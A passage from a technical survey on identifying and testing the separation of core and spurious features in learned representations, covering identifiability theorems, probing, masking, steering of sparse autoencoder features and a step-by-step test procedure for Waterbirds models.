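In the land-cover task, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy in Africa with location as side information and 62.5% with climate variables, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. According to Lin and colleagues, accuracy was lower with climate variables than with location because the climate variables contain information of their own about land cover, which violates the condition on core features.

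### ZIN on CelebA

In 2022, Lin and colleagues also tested ZIN on predicting whether a face in CelebA is smiling, with gender as the spurious feature. ZIN received no gender labels. Its side information was up to seven other attributes: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby.

| Method | Information about environments | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
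|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| EIIL | None | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| ZIN | One attribute | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN | Four attributes | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN | Seven attributes | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | Gender | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| IRM | Gender | 78.4% | 75.0% |

A single attribute gave no improvement, presumably because no split based on it changed how gender was linked to smiling. More attributes allowed better splits, although IRM with the true gender labels was still almost eight points ahead in the worst case. "High cheekbones" is a questionable choice of attribute. Smiling lifts the cheeks, so the attribute may partly be an effect of the label, which the condition on core features does not allow. The results therefore show that ZIN can help when its conditions hold only roughly, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem.

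The theorem also assumes that the input features are already separate, so ZIN only has to select among them. Lin and colleagues extend it to linear transformations but have no guarantee for general nonlinear representations. ZIN's conditions can therefore determine which features are core, but they do not show that a deep network will separate features that are mixed together.

### Unpaired domains

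Other theorems concern recovering both blocks from mixed inputs. The data come in several collections, called *domains*, with no information about which examples in different domains correspond. The *content* $c$ has the same distribution in every domain, the *style* $s$ has a different distribution in each, and the same smooth, invertible function $g$ turns them into the input $x=g(c,s)$ in all domains.

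Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, look for an encoder that loses no information and splits its output into a content code and a style code. The content code must have the same distribution in every domain, and the style code must be independent of the content code within each domain. They prove that if true content and style are independent and the domains differ enough, the learned content code is an invertible function of the true content, and the learned style code is an invertible function of the true style. Two domains can be enough, whereas some earlier results needed more than twice as many domains as style dimensions.

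Shrestha and Fu also prove a theorem that does not require knowing the block sizes. Spare style coordinates allow the same shortcut as in paired data, so they minimise the number of style coordinates in use. With three content and two style dimensions, the shortcut would use five style coordinates, while the correct solution uses two. The theorem also assumes that every combination of content and style can occur in every domain.

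These premises exclude the spurious correlations that this field studies. If content is independent of style in each domain and has the same distribution in all of them, the two are also independent in the pooled data:

$$\sum_n\alpha_n\,p(c)\,p_n(s)=p(c)\sum_n\alpha_n\,p_n(s),$$

where $\alpha_n$ is the share of the data from domain $n$. A background that is independent of the bird in this way cannot help predict a label that depends only on the bird. The theorem is thus about unmixing features in balanced data.

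Requiring a representation to have the same distribution in every environment is also risky when the distribution of the core features varies. Arjovsky and colleagues reject the requirement for this reason. In their Gaussian example, the core variable has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a representation with the same distribution in both could not store it unchanged.

### When matching distributions misses a mixed code

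It is harder to say how different the domains must be. Suppose 60% of the birds in each of two domains are waterbirds, and water backgrounds make up 90% of one domain and 30% of the other, regardless of the type of bird. A content code that recorded the background would have different distributions in the two domains. So would a code that recorded whether bird and background agree, since they agree in 58% of one domain and 46% of the other. Requiring the content code to have the same distribution in both domains therefore rules out both codes. But if exactly half the birds are waterbirds, bird and background agree in 50% of each domain, and the requirement no longer rules out the code that records agreement.

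Shrestha and Fu exclude such coincidences by assuming *domain variability*. Any set of content–style combinations that occurs in every domain, and that content alone does not define, must have different probabilities in at least two domains. Taken literally, this is impossible for continuous content that is independent of style. Choose two non-overlapping regions of content, $B_1$ and $B_2$, with equal probability, and any region $D$ of styles. Consider the set in which content is in $B_1$ if style is in $D$, and in $B_2$ otherwise. Its probability in domain $n$ is

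$$P(B_1)\,P_n(D)+P(B_2)\,\big(1-P_n(D)\big)=P(B_1),$$

which is the same for every $n$.

Because of this gap, a smooth encoder can meet every requirement Shrestha and Fu impose and still have a content code that mixes content with style. Let the content be two independent standard Gaussian variables, and let the content code be that pair rotated by an angle that depends on the style. The rotated pair has the same Gaussian distribution whatever the style, so the code is statistically independent of style and its distribution matches across any number of domains. Together with a clean style code, it preserves all the information. Ruling out this encoder requires a further assumption, for example about how content and style act on the input.

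### Differential independence

*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, a preprint from May 2026, allows content and style to be statistically dependent but assumes that any small change in content moves the input in a direction orthogonal to the one in which any small change in style moves it. In symbols, $J_c^\top J_s=0$, where $J_c$ and $J_s$ contain the derivatives of $g$ with respect to content and style. The learned generator must satisfy the same condition and reproduce the data in every domain.

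The theorem is relevant to spurious correlations because it allows dependence. For example, two collections of bird photographs could both contain 50% waterbirds, but the background could be more strongly correlated with the type of bird in one than in the other.

According to the theorem, matching the domains identifies the content block up to an invertible map, under the same domain-variability assumption as before. Orthogonality then identifies the style block too. For example, consider a two-pixel image $x=(c,s)$, and suppose the learned codes are $\hat c=c$ and $\hat s=s+0.5c$, so the style code is mixed with content. Raising $\hat s$ alone moves the image in the direction $(0,1)$. Raising $\hat c$ while holding $\hat s$ fixed requires $s$ to fall by half as much, which moves the image in the direction $(1,-0.5)$. The inner product of these directions is $-0.5$, not zero, so the mixed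 code violates the orthogonality condition.

Orthogonality also rules out the content code that rotates with style. To keep that code fixed while the style changes, the true content would have to rotate, so the image would move partly along content directions. Orthogonality therefore helps with the content block too, although the proof uses it only for style.

Orthogonality alone cannot identify content without data from different domains. In the two-pixel image, changing the 45-degree codes $(c+s)/\sqrt2$ and $(c-s)/\sqrt2$ also moves the image in perpendicular directions. Only the requirement that content have the same distribution in every domain can exclude these codes.

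The preprint proves that if the true directions are only roughly perpendicular, the content block is unaffected but the style code may contain traces of content. The further the angle is from 90 degrees, the larger these traces can be.

The preprint tested the method on two domains of MNIST digits. The style was the digit's colour in one domain and the background colour in the other, and both colours depended on the digit. When the generator varied the content with the style fixed, the full method kept the style consistent, but Shrestha and Fu's method and the new method without its orthogonality penalty did not. On animal faces, with pose as content and breed as style, Shrestha and Fu's method produced a lion, a wolf and a leopard from one fixed style. The examples from the full method show its generator working as intended, but the reported scores measure image quality and diversity, not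 what each code contains.

### Factors defined by the pixels they change

Matthes and colleagues define factors by how they act on the input, and need neither domains nor the assumption that the factors are statistically independent. In the strictest version of their theory, two factors are *mechanistically independent* if no pixel depends on both.

Suppose an image has one pixel on the bird, $x_1=c$, and one on the background, $x_2=s$. Changing $c$ affects only the first pixel, and changing $s$ only the second. If we rotate the codes by 45 degrees, each new code changes both pixels. A learner that requires each code to change only its own pixels therefore rejects this rotation, which nobody could detect from the Gaussian distribution alone. The argument depends only on which pixels change, so it still holds if bird and background have a correlation of 0.95.

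The theorem identifies each factor up to an invertible map and the order of the factors. It needs the assumption that no factor splits into smaller parts that act on separate pixels. Suppose the core block consists of a beak and feet that occupy different pixels. A learner with two codes could store the beak in one and the feet with the background in the other. The two codes would still act on different pixels, but the second would mix part of the core block with the background.

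The theorem requires correlated factors to vary independently, at least slightly, around every combination that occurs. In Dominoes images, the digit and the vehicle occupy separate halves, but if they always match, the data contain no independent changes to learn from. The theorem also treats all factors alike, so someone has to decide whether the digit or the vehicle is core.

### Factors that share pixels

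Now suppose that the spurious feature is the light. Let $c$ be the fraction of light that the bird's plumage reflects, and let $s$ be the brightness of the light. The bird pixel and the background pixel are

$$x_1=c\,s,\qquad x_2=s.$$

The two pixels determine both features, since $c=x_1/x_2$. But both features act on the bird pixel, so the assumption fails. Worse, the codes $\hat c=x_1$ and $\hat s=x_2$ act on separate pixels and reproduce every image perfectly. A learner that enforces the assumption would accept them, although $\hat c$ is mixed:

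| Bird | Plumage $c$ | Light $s$ | Bird pixel, $\hat c$ | Background pixel, $\hat s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, in full light | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Pale, in half light | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Matthes and colleagues also prove results under three weaker assumptions:

- Factors may share pixels, but neither may affect all the pixels that the other affects. This allows many shadows, reflections and partly hidden objects.
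- The true factors must describe the effects on pixels more sparsely than any mixture of them does. For factors with one dimension each, it is enough that they share less than half of the pixels they affect.
- The image must be a sum of parts, one for each factor. Higher-order versions relax this but require derivatives that are impractical to compute.

The light example violates all three. Every pixel that the plumage affects also responds to the light, the mixed codes give the sparser description, and the bird pixel is a product rather than a sum. The example also violates differential independence, because the plumage moves the image in the direction $(s,0)$ and the light in the direction $(c,1)$.

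The sparsity condition is too hard to optimise directly, so Matthes and colleagues tested a substitute that penalises pixels for responding to several codes. On synthetic data, training with this penalty reliably recovered the factors when the overlap was small, but became more likely to get stuck in poor solutions as the overlap grew.

### The conditions side by side

The last column of the table refers to what an analyst can check with the data that each method uses.

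| Assumption | What it identifies, and up to what change | How it fails | Can the data test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known environments, linear mixing, more environments than spurious dimensions (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | The core predictor; the representation is free of spurious features | Too few environments, nonlinear mixing, or core features whose link to the label changes | Partly: a held-out environment can refute stability, but the number of spurious dimensions is usually unknown |
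| Side information that disturbs every spurious link and no core link (Lin and colleagues) | Which of the given features are core, exactly | Side information that depends on the label directly, or misses a spurious feature | Not without knowing the core features |
| Domains with the same content distribution, and style independent of content (Shrestha and Fu) | Both blocks, each up to an invertible map | Correlated blocks, content that varies between domains, or codes that rotate with style | Partly: labels can reveal different class proportions, but domain variability concerns hidden features |
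| Domains with the same content distribution, and perpendicular effects on the input (*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*) | Both blocks, each up to an invertible map | Effects that are not perpendicular, which let content into the style code | Only for the learned generator, not for the true one |
| Factors that act on separate pixels and do not split further (Matthes and colleagues) | Every factor, up to an invertible map and their order, but not which is core | Shared light, shadows or transparency, or factors that never vary separately | Only if someone can change one factor and see which pixels respond |

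## How mixing is detected

Researchers can rarely check these assumptions in full, so they also test the trained representation. Some tests measure what a branch contains and others measure what the predictor uses, and a network can pass one kind and fail the other.

### Cosine similarity between branches

The quickest test compares the directions of the two branch vectors for each input. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

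Dong, Li and Li (2026) applied this test in *DiscoVL* to a model built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The model has two branches, one meant for general knowledge that carries over to new classes and the other for features specific to the training classes. In each of six layers, the mean absolute cosine between the branches was between 0.06 and 0.09, averaged over 11 datasets. Dong and colleagues conclude that the branches overlap very little.

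Perpendicular branches can still contain exactly the same information. Suppose that

$$z_C=(c,\,s),\qquad z_S=(-s,\,c).$$

The branches $(c,s)$ and $(-s,c)$ have a dot product of $-cs+sc=0$ for every input, but the second is the first rotated by 90 degrees, and both contain both features in full. Conversely, the branches $(10,c)$ and $(10,s)$ have a cosine close to 1 when $c$ and $s$ are small, although each contains only one feature. A low cosine therefore shows only that neither branch is roughly a scaled copy of the other. It also requires no special training, since two random directions in 512 dimensions have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.035.

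The same model shows that the cosine reveals little about mixing. A linear probe could read the class from the general branch with 67% to 69% accuracy, far above guessing, so that branch contains a lot of information about the class. The accuracy was 81% to 83% from the class-specific branch, and Dong and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the general branch is "class-agnostic". Some class information in the general branch may be unavoidable, because general knowledge about what things look like also helps to recognise them.

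### The right baseline for a cross-branch probe

A *cross-branch probe* tests whether one branch's feature can be read from another branch. In *FlowComposer*, He, Li and Chen (2026) ran this test on Troika, an earlier model that recognises combinations of an attribute and an object, such as "green apple". Troika has one branch for attributes, one for objects and one for combinations. For each image, they compared each branch's vector with the text vectors for all the attributes and objects, and chose the closest.

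They reason that if the branches were perfectly separate, the attribute branch would identify objects no better than random guessing. It did better on all three datasets, and the object branch also identified attributes better than random guessing. They conclude that the features remain entangled.

Random guessing is the wrong baseline here because attributes and objects are correlated. In MIT-States, one of the datasets, 115 attributes and 245 objects could form 28,175 pairs, but only 1,262 occur in training. Someone who knows only the object can therefore rule out most attributes.

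To estimate roughly how much this helps, suppose that all training pairs are equally common, and that we know the object exactly and guess at random among the attributes it had in training. An object with $k$ attributes accounts for $k/1262$ of the images, and we are right for $1/k$ of those. Each of the 245 objects therefore adds $1/1262$ to the accuracy, for a total of $245/1262$, or 19.4%. Half the pairs in the test set are new, and the guess is always wrong for these, which lowers the accuracy to about 9.7%. The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for each dataset and direction.

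| Dataset | Branch and what it predicts | Random guessing | Measured | Estimate from correlation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Object branch, attribute | 1.1% | 6.3% | 9.7% |
| MIT-States | Attribute branch, object | 0.5% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| UT-Zappos (shoes) | Object branch, attribute | 5.7% | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| UT-Zappos (shoes) | Attribute branch, object | 8.1% | 14.9% | 9.6% |
| C-GQA | Object branch, attribute | 0.3% | 2.1% | 5.9% |
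| C-GQA | Attribute branch, object | 0.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Only the attribute branch on UT-Zappos clearly exceeds the estimate. The estimates are crude, since real pairs are not equally common and the measured accuracies are averages over classes. The classifier was also not fitted to the training pairs, so it may not have fully used the correlation, and it would miss any information not aligned with the text vectors. The results are therefore consistent with almost no leakage, a small amount or a large amount.

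A low score can also mean that a branch contains little readable information of any kind. On C-GQA, the attribute branch identified its own attribute only 3.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the combination branch. Probing each branch for its own feature is therefore useful too.

### Balanced data for the probe

On balanced data, a probe on a clean branch predicts the other feature only at chance, so accuracy reliably above chance indicates leakage. The probe must also be trained on balanced data, because a probe trained on correlated data can fail to detect a leak.

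Suppose a core branch stores the bird type exactly, along with a noisy record of the background that is right 80% of the time. If bird and background agree in 95% of the probe's training images, the bird type predicts the background better than the noisy record does. A probe trained to predict the background will therefore rely on the bird type instead of the leaked record. On balanced test images it scores 50%, the same as if no background information had leaked. A probe trained on balanced images would use the leaked record and score 80%.

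Even when the background is balanced against the class label, it may correlate with species within a class. If the waterbirds photographed on water are mostly ducks and those on land are mostly gulls, a clean branch that records the species also reveals the background. Pasting each bird onto a randomly chosen background removes this correlation too.

### Stronger probes and conditional independence

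When an encoder trains against an adversary, the adversary's final accuracy shows only that the encoder has learned to defeat that adversary. A better test is to freeze the encoder and train a new probe from scratch, then try a nonlinear one. After LEACE, for example, small neural networks could still predict face attributes that linear probes could not.

When a nonlinear probe fails to recover a feature, this shows only that probes of the same kind, with the same amount of data and training, can't recover it. A larger probe, or one trained on more examples, might still succeed. Success on balanced data is more conclusive because it shows that the representation contains information about the feature.

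If balanced data are unavailable, one can use a conditional independence test to check whether the core branch depends on the spurious feature among examples with the same core features. This is straightforward if the core features have only a few possible values, since one can train and test a separate probe for each. The test fails if the recorded values are too coarse. For example, colour and digit were still correlated among the odd digits in Hu and Chen's experiment, so even a branch that encoded only the digit would appear to depend on colour.

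When the core feature is continuous, almost no two examples share a value, so the test has to compare examples with similar values. Any dependence it finds could then come from the remaining small differences in the core feature. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters (2020) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no general test can avoid this problem. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution that satisfies conditional independence, it also detects any given violation at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. A useful test therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the branch varies smoothly with the core feature.

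### Masking a branch

One can also set a branch to zero and measure the drop in accuracy. Dong and colleagues did this for classes seen in training and for new classes. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Dataset | Class-specific branch masked: training classes | Class-specific branch masked: new classes | General branch masked: training classes | General branch masked: new classes |
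|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −6.2 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −4.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −7.3 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | −7.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −4.5 |

The pattern is consistent across the datasets and is good evidence that the model uses the two branches for different purposes, but it does not show that the branches contain different features. A probe could predict the class from the general branch about two-thirds of the time, yet masking that branch reduced performance on the training classes by less than one point, so the rest of the model evidently did not depend on this information.

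Masking would give an equally clear pattern if both branches contained bird and background but the head used only the bird from one and only the background from the other. A large drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the head may never have received an all-zero branch in training. Replacing the branch with one from another image, as in Lee and colleagues' swap test, gives the head more familiar input but still measures only what the head uses.

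### Changing one feature in the input

The test closest to the definition of block separation is to change one feature of the input and see which parts of the representation change. If a core branch does not change when the background does, it does not depend on the background, however strongly bird and background were correlated in the training data. This conclusion holds only for the backgrounds tested, and the test requires edits that leave the bird unchanged. A branch that gives the same output for every image would also pass, so one has to check separately that the branch encodes the bird.

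The core branch can change very little when the background changes and still encode the background fully. Suppose the bird type $c$ and the background $s$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the core branch is $z_C=(c,\,0.01\,s)$. Replacing the bird with one of the other type moves this branch by 2, and replacing the background moves it by 0.02. Chew and Wang's Core Effect Percentage would be 99%, but a new head could multiply the second coordinate by 100 and recover the background perfectly. A small but nonzero change therefore needs to be checked with a probe.

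Some methods change a setting inside the network instead. In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) add small trainable updates to the weights of a frozen model that processes text, images or sound. They sort these updates into groups, such as semantic content and visual appearance. Each group has a gate, a number set by the user's instruction that controls how strongly the group acts. They then measure how much a small change in each gate changes the log-probability of the correct label.

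| Instruction | Sensitivity to core gates | Sensitivity to spurious gates |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on core features | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Ignore core features | 0.069 | 0.153 |

The instructions clearly change which groups of weights matter, but a gate controls weights rather than a feature of the input. The training loss doesn't prevent the "semantic" group from also responding to the colours of a film poster. During training, the target is the true label when the instruction emphasises core features and a label derived from the shortcut when it emphasises spurious ones. Two groups could learn to switch between these targets even if each responded to both kinds of feature.

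Chung and colleagues also removed spurious features from the input, and their model changed its predictions less often than models trained by full fine-tuning or with ordinary low-rank updates. This is more direct evidence of robustness, but it doesn't show what each group contains.

People divide features into core and spurious groups using categories they chose in advance. Measuring how well each group separates the labels could not replace that choice, because colour separates the labels better than shape in both of Lin and colleagues' accounts but is core in only one.

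### Accuracy on bias-conflicting examples

Kumar and colleagues recommend judging a removal method by the classifier it produces, because the probe's accuracy is unreliable. Their *spuriousness score* compares this classifier $f$ with a clean one that does not use the spurious concept:

$$\psi(f)=\left|\,1-\frac{A_f}{A_{\text{clean}}}\,\right|,$$

where $A_f$ and $A_{\text{clean}}$ are the two classifiers' accuracies on bias-conflicting examples. If the clean classifier gets 90% of these right and the one under test gets 60%, the score is 0.33. Dividing by the clean accuracy allows for the difficulty of the examples, so a hard task does not look like reliance on a shortcut.

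The score requires a clean classifier, which usually has to be trained on data where the concept does not vary or carries no information about the label. The score also doesn't distinguish between a classifier that uses the background and one whose representation has lost the information about the bird. If a removal method destroys the whole representation, the classifier guesses and gets 50% right, for a score of 0.44. This is worse than the score in the first example, even though the classifier ignores the background. Accuracy on bias-aligned examples helps tell the two cases apart, since it stays high when the classifier uses the background and falls to 50% when it guesses.

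A score of zero does not prove that the classifier ignores the background. Kumar and colleagues proved that a maximum-margin classifier can use the background even when it doesn't need to. In the earlier example with six images, the maximum-margin rule for the bird type is the sign of $7c+s$. Like a clean classifier, it classifies all six correctly, including the two bias-conflicting ones, so the score is zero. But for a less typical waterbird on land, with $c=0.2$ and $s=-2$, the rule gives $1.4-2=-0.6$ and misclassifies it as a landbird.

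Accuracy on bias-conflicting examples also cannot reveal information that the head ignores, such as Sevetlidis's appended statistic.

### Agreement between training runs

Another test is to repeat training with different random seeds and compare the resulting representations. Nelson and colleagues (2026) distinguish *statistical identifiability*, meaning that repeated runs give consistent representations, from *structural identifiability*, meaning that the representations match the true factors. Agreement across seeds is evidence of statistical identifiability, but only structural identifiability implies that core and spurious features are separated.

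Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, can produce the same components on every run even when each one mixes $C$ and $S$. In the earlier covariance example, where $C$ and $S$ have a correlation of 0.8, the first component is $(C+S)/\sqrt2$, with variance 1.8, and the second is $(C-S)/\sqrt2$, with variance 0.2. Given enough data, every run finds these two components, up to sign. Networks trained with the same architecture, loss and data can similarly agree because they share a bias toward the same mixed code.

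Two runs can encode the core features differently without mixing in spurious ones. If one run stores a standard Gaussian core feature as $c$ and another stores it as $c^3$, each code is an invertible function of that feature alone. The correlation between the codes is 0.77, so a linear comparison would explain only 60% of the variance. A comparison that allows nonlinear maps avoids this problem. If no invertible function relates the core blocks of two runs, at least one block omits core information or contains other information.

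### What the DCI-ES scores certify

All these tests are easier to interpret when the true features are known. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, created such a case with language. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with known values for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive);
- tense (present or past);
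- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative);
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

The researchers then made two values, such as the science domain and positive sentiment, occur together more often, with correlations of up to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation.

Mueller and colleagues ran the sentences through two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They extracted features from the models' internal vectors using linear probes, trained with concept labels, and *sparse autoencoders*, trained without them. A sparse autoencoder turns a vector into a much longer one with few active entries, called features, and reconstructs the original from these. Three of the types of sparse autoencoder they tested work on single sentences, and one, the sparse shift autoencoder, works on differences between the vectors of two sentences.

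The first measure was the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). For each concept value, it finds the feature most correlated with that value in training, then averages these features' correlations with their values on the test set. Probes scored highest up to a correlation of 0.9 between the two concepts. The shift autoencoder's score stayed steady even at a correlation of 1. But the MCC does not measure what else a feature correlates with, and the same feature can be selected for both concepts. The steady score therefore does not show that the autoencoder separated two concepts that always occurred together.

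*DCI-ES* is a more detailed set of scores, of which the study used four. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of feature $i$'s total importance that comes from predicting concept $j$, and let $K$ be the number of concepts. The *disentanglement* of feature $i$ is

$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

With two concepts, a feature that matters for only one scores 1, a feature whose importance is split 90% to 10% scores 0.53, and one whose importance is split equally scores 0. *Completeness* ($C$) applies the same formula to each concept and is high if a single feature has all the importance for that concept. *Informativeness* ($I$) is a probe's accuracy in predicting the concepts from all the features. *Explicitness* ($E$) is high if a simple probe does as well as a complex one.

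Different combinations of perfect scores certify different things. The examples in the table are codes for two continuous features, $c$ and $s$.

| Scores equal to 1 | The code matches the true features up to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ and $E$ | Any invertible linear map | $(c+s,\;c-s)$ |
| $D$, $C$ and $I$ | Order, and a separate invertible function of each feature | $(s^3,\;c^3)$ |
| $D$, $C$, $I$ and $E$ | Order and sign | $(-s,\;c)$ |

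The first row allows fully mixed coordinates, so high informativeness and explicitness are no evidence of separation. The other two rows are much stronger, but they require features that vary continuously. Suppose $c$ and $s$ are each $\pm 1$ and the code is $(c+0.1\,s,\;s)$. The sign of the first coordinate gives $c$ and the second coordinate gives $s$. A simple classifier therefore needs only one coordinate for each, and all four scores can equal 1. But the first coordinate takes four different values, which determine $s$ as well as $c$. The concepts in the study were all categorical, so its scores could miss this kind of mixing.

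The autoencoders had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low completeness. Most features appeared to follow a single concept, and each concept was split across many features. With most types of autoencoder, a probe needed about ten features to come close to its best performance.

### Steering one concept among four

These scores suggested that changing one feature would affect only one concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by *steering*, or setting a feature to a chosen value and letting the model continue. For each concept value, they took the feature that tracked it most closely and set that feature to five times its highest activation in training. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept.

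They defined *selectivity* as the size of the intended change divided by the summed sizes of the changes in the other concepts' values. Perfect selectivity would be infinite, and a score below 1 means the side effects together exceed the intended effect. The table gives the mean score over features, with the best feature's score in brackets.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
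|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Every mean selectivity is below 1. A feature meant for "science" can affect seven values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.29 means that the average side effect is about half as large as the intended effect. The measure somewhat overstates side effects because it counts a shift in tense twice, once for "past" and once for "present". A stronger correlation in training did not consistently make selectivity worse, so that correlation cannot be the main cause of the side effects.

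They also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. The features therefore hardly interacted, but each could still have large side effects. Suppose one feature raises "science" by 2 and "positive" by 1, while another raises "science" by 1 and "positive" by 2. Steering both raises each concept by 3, which is exactly the sum of the separate effects, even though each feature changes both concepts.

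A side effect does not prove that the steered feature was mixed. If a language model has learned to write more positively about science, changing only "science" in a middle layer could alter the sentiment in later layers. Such downstream effects cannot be the whole explanation, because selectivity was also low for the sparse shift autoencoders, which worked on the last layer, where the probes measured the effects. The feature that detects a concept may also not be the one that controls it. When Mueller and colleagues instead chose features by their estimated effect on the output, the effects grew but selectivity was slightly lower. Setting a feature to five times its usual maximum may also push the model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text.

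The study therefore gives strong evidence that good correlational scores do not guarantee selective control, at least for these two small models and simple sentences, but weaker evidence about where the mixing occurs.

### A test procedure

The tests work best when the analyst first establishes what they can detect. For a two-branch model trained on Waterbirds, the analyst could proceed as follows.

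1. **State the claim.** Decide which features are core and what "separated" means. A claim that the predictions ignore the background needs different tests from a claim that the core branch contains no trace of it.
2. **Build balanced data.** Paste each bird onto backgrounds chosen at random. Keep separate images for training the probe and for testing it, with no bird in both sets.
3. **Check for false alarms.** Put the same birds on plain grey and compute their core codes, which cannot contain a background. Assign each code a random background label, and train the probe to predict it. Accuracy reliably above 50% on the test images means that the test itself is faulty.
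4. **Plant a leak.** Add a known trace of the assigned background to the grey codes, and find the weakest trace that the probe detects. Appending an exact record, as Sevetlidis did, is too easy a test. Use a faint linear trace first, and then a product such as $a\cdot s$, where $s$ is the background sign and $a$ is the sign of another coordinate, unrelated to the background and positive half the time. A linear probe should miss the product, and a nonlinear one should find it.
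5. **Check the sample size.** Using equal groups as small as the 56 waterbirds on land gives 224 test images, and a guessing probe's accuracy then has a standard error of 3.3 points. A leak that reveals the background in one image out of ten raises the expected accuracy to only 55%, which would often go unnoticed. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 620 images.
6. **Probe the real codes.** Train new linear and nonlinear probes to read both features from both branches. The core branch should reveal the bird but not the background, and the spurious branch the reverse.
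7. **Edit the inputs.** Change only the background and then only the bird, and record how much each branch moves. If a branch moves slightly when it should stay still, train a probe on its codes for the edited images.
8. **Test what the predictor uses.** Measure accuracy on bias-conflicting examples, and the effect of masking or steering each branch. If others may reuse the representation, also fit a new head to correlated data and test it on balanced data.
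9. **Repeat with new seeds.** Run steps 6 to 8 on every trained model and report each result, because an average can hide a run in which the branches stayed mixed.

If the probe misses a planted leak in step 4, it can't be relied on to find a real leak of that size in step 6, so a negative result there is no evidence of separation. The analyst needs a stronger probe or more data before going on.
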